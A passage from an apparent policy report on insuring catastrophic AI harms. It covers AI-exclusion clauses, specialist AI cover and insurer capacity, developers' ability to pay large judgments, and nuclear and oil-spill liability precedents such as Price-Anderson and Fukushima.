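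Now suppose that half of that 1% comes from a flaw in an underlying model that all 10,000 firms share. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But in 199 years out of 200 the insurer pays about $50 million, and in the other it pays about $10 billion, which is a century of premiums. The insurer therefore needs access to $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover costs an extra $500 million a year, five times the expected losses.

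Spreading the firms across several models helps somewhat. With three equally popular models with unrelated flaws, one flaw would cost about $3.3 billion, but an insurer would expect such a loss about once every 67 years instead of once every 200.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also damage thousands of buildings at once. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses and has a measurable strength, so insurers and reinsurers can agree on when it happened and how bad it was. A model failure might come from an update that makes the system worse at one type of question, a security hole, or a regulator's order to withdraw the model, and none of these has an obvious scale. Leung and colleagues conclude that a failure at a major model provider meets the criterion of randomness but not those of independence, bounded loss and affordable premium. They rate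 hallucinations, which usually harm one firm's customers at a time, as insurable on all six of their criteria.

A frontier developer's own policy would add to the problem, because the same flaw could lead to claims against both the developer and the businesses that use its model. An insurer that covered both would then pay twice.

### From silent cover to exclusions

The wording of most business insurance policies predates generative AI and doesn't mention it. If a shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice and a customer gets hurt, the insurer may have to pay under the shop's general liability policy, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout notes that courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent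 cover, for which insurers charged no matching premium.

Insurers had the same experience with hacking. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, insurers discovered about twenty years ago that their ordinary policies were covering data breaches that nobody had factored into the premiums. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard wording that many US insurers use, took the equivalent first step for AI in January 2026. (People in the trade call this office ISO, but it has no connection with the standards body behind ISO 31000.) It published three optional clauses for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own description:

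- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes claims such as defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes cover for personal and advertising injury only.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the independent insurance agents' association, Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This is wide enough to cover everything a frontier developer sells. A developer with the broadest clause in its policy therefore loses cover for nearly all of its business, while a bakery with the same clause loses cover for a few of its activities.

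The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with a clause for policies that protect directors and professional firms. CSIS quotes the clause as excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation of AI use alone might remove cover.

US insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April, and that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026 and cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests.

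These figures show that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but are weaker evidence of how many policies now exclude it. AIG obtained approval and then said it had no current plans to use the clause. In July, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that the extent of adoption would become clearer as customers renewed their policies, and that some insurers might prefer to charge extra for AI risks. Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

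The new clauses remove less coverage for the largest disasters than they seem to. Trout thought in 2025 that existing policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions might not have applied to a biological attack like the one in the opening example, but the limits on an ordinary liability policy would have covered only a tiny fraction of $50 billion.

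### Insurers' reasons and brokers' objections

Insurers mostly cite accumulation and missing data as their reasons. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. A human inspector might miss one defective item, but the camera could approve an entire defective batch and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history to use in pricing this risk.

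Insurers also expect more AI-related lawsuits. Insurance Journal reports a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in these lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. CSIS traces similar figures to Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance. According to McMullin, most of the cases have involved intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or securities law. Insurers are therefore retreating mainly from ordinary commercial claims, and their retreat is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

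Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurance available. Without them, an underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to accept, might refuse a customer altogether because one activity is impossible to price.

Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, object that broad exclusions make policies unpredictable. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh's Nick Studer argued that AI will often be one of several causes of a familiar kind of loss, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others. If a warehouse burns down after AI software postponed an inspection, a court would have to decide whether the fire arose out of AI.

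Marsh has a commercial interest here, since clients won't pay for cover that may turn out to be worthless. The argument is still a good one for the warehouse, but it is weaker for a frontier developer, whose model would be at the centre of any catastrophe that led to a claim.

### What the market offers and what customers want

A small specialist market has developed as other insurers have added exclusions. Armilla sells AI liability policies with limits of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that the company can quote a price within an hour, based on factors such as the customer's business and the model the customer uses. OpenAI has reportedly assembled about $300 million of cover for AI risks. That is far more than a specialist policy provides,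 but less than a third of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic property damage.

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They paired each of 55 threats, including hallucination, deepfake fraud and stolen data, with each of 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusion clauses. They coded all 1,430 combinations as covered, unclear, excluded or having no public position, based on insurers' websites, regulatory filings and the trade press. Three people coded each combination separately, used AI models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

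| Code | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a public position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 53% |
| Unclear (silent cover) | 127 | 28% |
| Excluded | 91 | 20% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The result is less encouraging for buyers than it looks, because "covered" often means only that an insurer's website names the threat. The policy itself may contain conditions that defeat a claim. Leung and colleagues had no access to signed contracts, and they describe their count of covered combinations as an upper limit.

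Counting combinations also does not reflect the amounts of money involved. Three products, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla and the cyber insurer Coalition, account for 115 of the 243 covered combinations. Berkley's clause accounts for 39 of the 91 exclusions, while Verisk's clauses, which any US insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt, account for only three, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captured.

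CSIS describes a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that checks 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of business insurance. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. This gives nearly the opposite impression from Leung's count. The two are compatible because the table covers policies that most companies already have, while more than half of the items in Leung's list are specialist AI products.

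Neither count shows much cover for catastrophes. Only one of Leung's 55 threats, the failure of a model that many firms share, is systemic. None of the 26 products covered losses that spread across policyholders in this way.

The survey behind Jia and colleagues' study suggests that business customers want more cover than the market offers. The Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies, commissioned it in February 2025. The 600 respondents, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, all had influence over their company's insurance. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Cyberattacks were the most common concern, followed by liability to customers and suppliers.

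The sample included only companies that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so it left out the least interested firms. Jia and colleagues found the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advised caution. Firms that say in a survey that they would pay 10% more may also not do so when they buy a policy.

More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI, so exclusions may surprise many of them. Demand was highest among firms that had suffered severe AI failures, which is consistent with adverse selection. An insurer that charged everyone the average price would attract too many of the customers most likely to claim.

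The survey had no questions about catastrophes, and its respondents were companies that use AI, so it doesn't show that frontier developers want to insure against mass casualties. Shavell's model gives a reason to expect that they don't.

### How much money there is

An insurer's capacity is the largest loss it is able and willing to cover. A big company usually buys cover from several insurers in layers. One might pay the first $50 million of a claim, another the next $100 million, and so on. Trout based his $20 billion estimate on the largest single policies and on some companies holding several. Those policies run to a few billion dollars for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators.

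That figure is the most coverage that mature industries can obtain, and it is 400 times the largest specialist AI policy. In 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that catastrophes costing the low tens of billions would strain the private market without exceeding it, so the estimate has hardly changed.

US property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus (their assets minus what they expect to owe) of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, the year of Trout's data. Even if it had grown by 10% a year since then, it would be only about $1.5 trillion now.

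Almost none of this surplus is free to cover AI. It backs policies held by homeowners, drivers and businesses across the country, and Trout roughly estimates the total limits on those policies at $30–45 trillion. Unexpected claims equal to about 3% of those limits would use up the entire surplus. An insurer that committed all its reserves to one AI developer would have nothing left to pay claims from a bad hurricane season.

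Comparing these sums with deaths requires a dollar value for each death. US regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, somewhat more than the round $10 million in the earlier examples.

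| Deaths | Value at $13.7 million each | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $685 million | A rich developer on its own |
| 1,000 | $13.7 billion | The private insurance market, close to its limit |
| 5,000 | $68.5 billion | More than insurers would cover for one company |
| 50,000 | $685 billion | A government |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | Nobody in full, since this is nearly half of a year's US economic output |

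Insurance could make the difference only in a narrow range of losses. At $13.7 million a death, a loss of 50 lives, about the smallest that California counts as a catastrophe, would cost almost fourteen times the limit of the largest specialist AI policy. A developer with several billion dollars could pay for that without insurance. At the same value per death, $20 billion would cover about 1,460 deaths. Beyond that, the victims would depend on the developer's own assets or the state. The richest technology companies might be able to pay for 5,000 deaths, since Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions each.

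Courts do not use the value of a statistical life to set damages, and an award for a death may be much lower or higher. The bands mostly hold either way. At a tenth of the official value, 50,000 deaths would still come to $68.5 billion, more than three times what one company could insure, and a million deaths would come to $1.37 trillion, more than the whole surplus in 2023. These sums leave out injuries, property damage and lost business.

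### Pricing a disaster with no history

Insurers can sometimes estimate losses without a long record of claims. A city may have had only one or two severe hurricanes in living memory, so insurers there rely on catastrophe models. Modellers use weather records and physics to simulate tens of thousands of years of storms. For each storm, they calculate the wind at every insured address and use engineering data to estimate the damage to each type of building. Then they apply the terms of each policy to work out what the insurer would pay. If losses exceed $10 billion in 1,000 out of 100,000 simulated years, the insurer treats $10 billion as its once-a-century loss.

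Simulation would partly work for AI. Epidemiologists can simulate how a disease spreads, so a modeller could estimate deaths and costs for a range of biological attacks. Jia and colleagues recommend simulation for generative AI risks in general because claims data are scarce. The difficulty is deciding how many attacks to include in each simulated year, because that number can't be derived from physics or past records.

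Terrorism modellers face the same difficulty. They can calculate what a truck bomb would do to a particular building, and they use expert judgement and game theory to estimate which buildings attackers would prefer, but the overall number of attacks is still largely a guess. Insurers therefore rely heavily on limiting how much they insure within a short distance of any likely target, and in the United States they also have a government backstop.

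An AI insurer could copy the distance rule by adding up its exposure to each model. If 4,000 customers with policy limits of $5 million depend on the same model, one flaw in that model could cost the insurer up to $20 billion. It can decide that this is too much without knowing the odds, but it has to ask its customers which models they use. In a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey quoted by CSIS, insurers admitted that they collected little of this information.

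Cyber insurers started in the 1990s with narrow policies and low limits, then expanded as claims came in. According to CSIS, this took about 20 years, and a series of large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 supplied much of the evidence. CSIS also cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of the industry, who argue that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

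Trout and colleagues doubt that AI insurers can learn from claims in the same way, because the technology changes too fast. They report that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a claim from two years ago involved agents that could handle tasks only 1/64 as long as today's agents can. They want insurers to use test results in place of old claims, and to get customers' usage data from the companies that supply the models.

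The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. This works for common errors because a tester can count them. If a system answers 3,000 representative questions without a mistake, its error rate is very probably below 0.1%. No comparable set of trials can measure how often someone will succeed in using a model to build a weapon, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

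An insurer could still set a price. For $20 billion of cover, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a total loss each year means an expected annual cost of $20 million. Across the range of 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37, the expected cost runs from $0.7 million to $540 million. But if investors want an extra 5% a year for committing $20 billion, that adds $1 billion whatever the odds are, so the premium would be between about $1 billion and $1.54 billion. Uncertainty about the odds would therefore affect the premium less than the cost of committing the money.

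A global reinsurer that could spread the risk widely might need only an extra 0.5%, or $100 million. The premium would then be between about $101 million and $641 million, depending almost entirely on which estimate of the odds the two sides accepted. The developer would have good reason to argue for the lowest estimate, and the insurer would have no past cases to refute it with.

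## Developers' financial filings and contracts

A developer has reason to understate the danger when bargaining with an insurer, but to disclose it when selling shares to the public, because investors can sue over a danger it left out. Anthropic had this reason to disclose in October 2026, when it published the prospectus that US law requires before a company's first public share sale.

### What Anthropic told investors about its insurance

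Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. The company also doubts that insurers have the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It adds that its existing insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

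Anthropic has already faced one large claim, a copyright suit by authors that it settled for $1.5 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the whole settlement. Copyright suits are a familiar kind of claim, and this settlement was less than a tenth of the $20 billion that insurers might cover for a single company. Anthropic could afford to pay the rest, since the whole settlement equals about 1% of the money it now holds, so it makes sense to say that Anthropic retained this risk.

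Sellers also notes the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders or regulators accuse a company's leaders of failing in their duties. These policies usually exclude claims for injury and death, so if a disaster caused the share price to fall sharply, the policy could protect the executives who approved the model but would not compensate the victims' families.

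### What a warning to investors can prove

Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus omitted an important fact. Because a missing warning could cost billions and an extra one costs almost nothing, lawyers include every risk they can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing. A company could print the same sentence about insurers whether it put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or one in ten, so the warning is no evidence about the odds. It is also weak evidence about insurers, because no insurer wrote it.

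The passage is better evidence of what Anthropic knows. After a disaster, victims' lawyers could quote it in court, and the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen harm on this scale or a shortage of insurance cover.

Specific statements are more informative than general ones because a lawyer can't copy them from another company's prospectus and events could prove them wrong. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reported for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add such a statement. It said that, on the company's internal estimates, future models might soon cross its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company said that no current model had been found to cross it.

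The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thinks it mentions the danger but understates it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In his view, Anthropic treats most problems with controlling its models as routine engineering because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can. Chakravorti objects instead that the document addresses the wrong people, and he wants a second prospectus written for the public.

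Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model for safety reasons, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company postponed its next training run. The warning makes this kind of caution easier, because a shareholder suing over the delay would have to explain why the warning wasn't enough.

Other developers have published less. In their annual reports, Microsoft and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, warn in general terms that problems with AI could lead to lawsuits and damage their reputations. OpenAI has confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale, which Parekh (2026), in the investment newsletter *AI*, expects next year. Until then, outsiders have no comparable document from OpenAI.

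### Captive insurers and investors' money

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had discussed forming a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover comes from the same report, though one person familiar with the policy said it was much too high. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of a $20 billion judgment.

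A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, so the premiums stay within the corporate group. Suppose a developer pays its captive $1 billion a year for five years, and a court then awards victims $20 billion. The captive pays the $5 billion it holds, and the developer owes the other $15 billion. The developer would be left owing the same $15 billion if it had kept the premiums in its own bank account, because no outsider promised to pay anything.

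A captive does make it more likely that money will be there when victims claim, because managers can't easily spend its reserve on computer chips. It can also buy reinsurance directly. If it paid a reinsurer to cover $2 billion of the loss, the group would no longer bear that $2 billion. But a captive has little reason to inspect its owner as carefully as an outside insurer would. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, would not let a developer satisfy an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

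Holding investors' money in reserve does transfer some risk from the founders to the investors, who, unlike the people a model might kill, agreed to bear it.

### Whom a contract can bind

Developers' contracts with customers can shift risk away from the developer or toward it. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given customers some indemnities, or promises to cover claims, with no upper limit. Indemnities in the AI business typically cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright, and they move that risk from the customer to the developer. If copyright owners sued 1,000 business customers for $20 million each over the same flaw, uncapped indemnities would make the developer responsible for up to $20 billion in claims.

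Developers usually shift risk to consumers through their terms of service. These terms disclaim any promise that the model is accurate or fit for a purpose, and they limit damages. OpenAI's consumer terms, for instance, have capped its total liability at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Under that cap, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and loses $50,000 after following bad advice could recover at most $240. Courts in many places refuse to enforce such limits when someone has been injured or killed.

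These contract terms bind only the people who agreed to them. If an attack kills someone who was not a party to the contract, the family can sue the developer as if the terms did not exist.

The terms do bind the attacker. Many require users to obey a usage policy and to cover the developer's losses if they break it, so in principle a developer facing a $50 billion judgment could seek that money from whoever made the weapon. But an indemnity is worth only what the person giving it can pay, so the attacker's is effectively worthless. The same problem arises when a small company builds a medical product on a developer's model and promises to cover any claims. If the company has $3 million and a court awards $100 million against the developer, the developer can recover at most $3 million from the company.

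Anthropic's legal form takes slightly more account of outsiders than a contract does. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated public purpose. But Delaware, where the company is registered, lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, so bystanders have no power to make the directors consider their interests.

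### Who could pay $20 billion, or $500 billion

Whether a third party with a valid claim gets paid therefore depends on how much money the developer has. Trout asked in 2025 whether the leading companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He thought it could well bankrupt Anthropic unless investors stepped in, putting the company's value at about $60 billion and its annualised revenue at about $2 billion.

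Those figures are badly out of date. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who also planned to sell. The company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

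AP also reports a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months, but that figure is a poor measure of the company's ability to pay because $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable it had to record a larger debt to the noteholders, though no cash left the company. The operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter, according to 吕.

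Its commitments to suppliers are a heavier burden. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, with about $70 billion of it due within a year. 吕 adds that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and that about $214 billion depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel before the deal takes effect. Anthropic now passes Trout's test easily, because even if it earned nothing for a year, it could pay the $70 billion and a $20 billion judgment and have roughly $120 billion left for salaries and other expenses.

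OpenAI is harder to judge because it doesn't publish its accounts. Investors valued it at $852 billion as of June, according to The State of AI, a newsletter. 吕 reports market talk that OpenAI has since cut its target for a new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it hopes for from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would use up that entire round. OpenAI could probably still pay, but Trout worried in 2025 that a liability on this scale might frighten its investors into pulling out. Investors who are already bargaining the price down seem more likely to do that.

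SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion from its share sale in June, including extra shares sold by its banks, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Trout counted Elon Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion, in xAI's favour. That fortune may reassure lenders, but victims could not normally reach it, because shareholders, including parent companies, usually don't have to pay a company's debts. If a group keeps its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets, the rest of the group's wealth may not be available to victims.

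The older technology companies are in the strongest financial position. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 lists about $96 billion in cash and securities and a profit of about $100 billion, and Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2025 are almost the same. Both have since spent heavily on data centres, and in 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion to fund its own (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). Most of their income comes from advertising and software that would probably survive an AI disaster.

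The second test is the $500 billion loss from the section on economic models, which equals about 36,500 deaths at the US government's figure of $13.7 million per death.

| Developer | Known resources | $20 billion judgment | $500 billion judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $96 billion in cash and securities (end of 2024), about $100 billion yearly profit | Yes | Perhaps, over several years |
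| Microsoft | About $95 billion in cash and short-term investments (June 2025), about $102 billion yearly profit | Yes | Perhaps, over several years |
| Anthropic | Up to about $212 billion after its share sale, with about $70 billion due to suppliers within a year | Yes | Only by raising nearly $300 billion after the disaster |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $85.7 billion raised in June | Probably, if the parent pays | Not from cash |
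| OpenAI | No published accounts; seeking about $20 billion | Probably | Very unlikely |
| Mistral, as of mid-2025 | Worth about $6 billion | No | No |

Mistral, a French developer, represents the smaller start-ups in Trout's list. It could not have paid $20 billion even by selling the whole company. The judgments about whether each company could pay $500 billion are rough and depend mostly on how its value changes in the weeks after the disaster.

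### Turning a valuation into cash

Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, three times the $500 billion judgment. That valuation is the price of the latest shares sold multiplied by the total number of shares, including the many that were not for sale. Investors paid $81.3 billion in cash, about 5% of the valuation, and did not offer to buy the remaining shares at that price.

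Share prices also move quickly. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the sale price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Its value rose by half a trillion dollars in one morning, on no news about the business. A disaster would lower the price.

How much of a valuation can pay for harm depends on what the business is worth afterwards. Let J be the judgment, C the company's cash, and B the value of the rest of the business after the disaster. The company has to find J − C from new investors. They will supply it only if

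B > J − C,

because otherwise they would be paying more than they got. For Anthropic, J is $500 billion and C is at most about $212 billion, so it would need at least $288 billion. Before the disaster, the rest of the business was worth about $1.5 trillion less the cash, or $1.29 trillion. Anthropic could in theory pay the judgment as long as the disaster destroyed less than about 78% of that value.

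It might well destroy more if customers left or a regulator stepped in. Trout points out that most of a start-up's worth lies in its algorithms, brand and staff, which lose value quickly when a company is failing, and that staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Anthropic also couldn't sell some of its equipment, because it doesn't own it. According to capefearadvisors' investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic.

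Even if the business kept most of its value, Anthropic would have to sell shares worth more than three times the record sale it had just made, to buyers who knew that nearly all their money would go to victims. Years of appeals would give the company more time to raise the money, but nervous lenders and employees could leave in the meantime.

### What bankruptcy does to the unpaid part

When a company can't pay its debts, a bankruptcy court divides what it has. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a mortgage on a data centre, are paid first. Victims of an accident usually rank with ordinary suppliers, and everyone in that group receives the same percentage of what they are owed.

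Suppose a developer has $200 billion left after paying its secured lenders. It owes victims $500 billion, and suppliers claim another $300 billion because it broke long-term contracts for computing power. (Suppliers must try to resell the capacity, so their claims would be smaller than the contracts' full value.) With $800 billion in claims, each creditor receives 25 cents on the dollar. Victims get $125 billion, instead of the $200 billion they would have received without the contracts. If 36,500 people died, that is about $3.4 million per death, out of $13.7 million owed.

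Others bear the remaining $375 billion. Families lose a parent's income, hospitals treat people who can't pay, and the state pays for disability benefits and cleanup. The court may also give victims shares in the reorganised company instead of some of the cash, which makes their compensation depend on the success of the developer that harmed them.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, helps companies raise money for useful things such as cancer drugs and railways, because few people would buy shares if a lawsuit against the company could take their house. The rule works fairly well when the people who might not get paid are lenders and suppliers, because they can check a company's accounts, charge more or ask for a guarantee. The lenders who financed Anthropic's leased chips got a guarantee from the chip designer Broadcom, which covers $29 billion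 of the $35 billion in financing. Victims of a catastrophe have the same priority as suppliers in bankruptcy, but they had no chance to ask for a guarantee.

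## Evidence from other industries with catastrophic risks

Future victims cannot ask a company for a guarantee, but a legislature can require one on their behalf. The US Congress did this for nuclear power in 1957 and, on a much smaller scale, for offshore oil in 1990. After the attacks of September 2001, it also backed terrorism insurance with public money. Only some of these arrangements have since faced a disaster.

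### American nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, utilities hesitated to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. The government's share had fallen to $105 million by 1978, and today the owners of large reactors and their insurers provide all the money up to the cap.

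The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the current amounts for one accident:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $750 million |
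| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A retrospective premium is a payment that every member of a pool makes after any member has an accident. Suppose a nuclear accident does $3 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all the reactors in the pool split the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so after a much larger accident the owners could take more than six years to pay in full.

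Claims after a nuclear accident are simpler than ordinary lawsuits. The reactor's owner is responsible for all the damage, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it, and after a severe release the owner must give up most of its legal defences. Insurers exclude nuclear accidents from all their other policies so that they don't pay several times for one event. An insurer that covered both an AI developer and its customers might have to pay claims from all of them after a single failure.

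The insurance is also cheap. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover in 2025, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the limit, less than the 0.5% that a global reinsurer might want just for committing its money in the earlier example of AI cover. Claims have been small for more than 60 years and the insurers share each site's risk among themselves, which probably explains much of the low price.

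It is less clear that the scheme makes reactors safer. An owner who causes an accident pays the same retrospective premium as the other owners, so the premium does little to punish carelessness, though it gives owners a reason to watch each other. Reddy, a blogger who considers nuclear power as a model for AI, argues that this is partly why the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

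That explanation looks incomplete given the sums involved. If each reactor had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that exhausted the pool, the chance across all 95 would be about 1%, and each owner's expected payment would be about $1.5 million a year per reactor. A large reactor earns that in a day or two. The industry founded the institute in 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, when owners were much more worried that another accident would close every plant in the country.

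### The Supreme Court's ruling on the cap

People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the $560 million cap, and a federal district court agreed with them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) reports that the court found the cap allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally put the cost of accidents on only a few citizens. The second reason is close to Hansson's moral objection to a risk that one group bears for another group's benefit.

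The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision the following year in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). It held that Congress could reasonably cap liability to encourage private companies to build reactors. It also thought the Act gave the neighbours a fair exchange. Instead of having to sue a utility that might soon run out of money, victims had a guaranteed fund, no need to prove fault, and a promise that Congress would take further action if the fund was too small.

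To decide whether the neighbours could sue, the Court had to ask whether the Act had exposed them to danger, and it accepted that Duke Power would probably not have finished the plants without the Act. The cap therefore helped to create the risk as well as determining who would pay for it, which makes the exchange look less fair than it would if the plants were going to exist either way. Congress, unlike Duke Power, at least had some authority to impose that risk on its citizens.

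### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Insurers had $140 million available, and their staff were already offering money when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent, and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

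This was a good test of how quickly the scheme could pay, but not of how much it could pay, because the cost stayed within the first layer. No accident since has exceeded that layer, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium for harm to the public.

When a tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in March 2011, Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable for damages without a cap. But the law required only ¥120 billion of cover per site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

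TEPCO therefore owed the full amount and had no way to pay it. Bankruptcy would have put the victims behind the company's bondholders, who had first claim on its assets. Instead, the government created a fund in 2011 to advance the compensation money, and in 2012 it paid ¥1 trillion for a controlling stake in the company. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund over decades, in effect paying a kind of retrospective premium that nobody had agreed to in advance. The arrangement came at a bad time for the other utilities, because every reactor in Japan had shut down by May 2012 and most stayed shut for years.

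If three reactors failed at one site in the United States, the liability cap would be $47.8 billion, because the retrospective premiums apply to each reactor. That is about half of the Fukushima damages, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. Once damages exceed the money available, the outcome is similar under US and Japanese law, because the state decides how much victims get. Japan's unlimited liability helps taxpayers by letting the state recover more of the cost from the company later.

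### BP and the Deepwater Horizon spill

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required BP to pay the whole cost of the clean-up but capped its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. A public fund, financed by a tax on oil, could pay up to $1 billion per spill.

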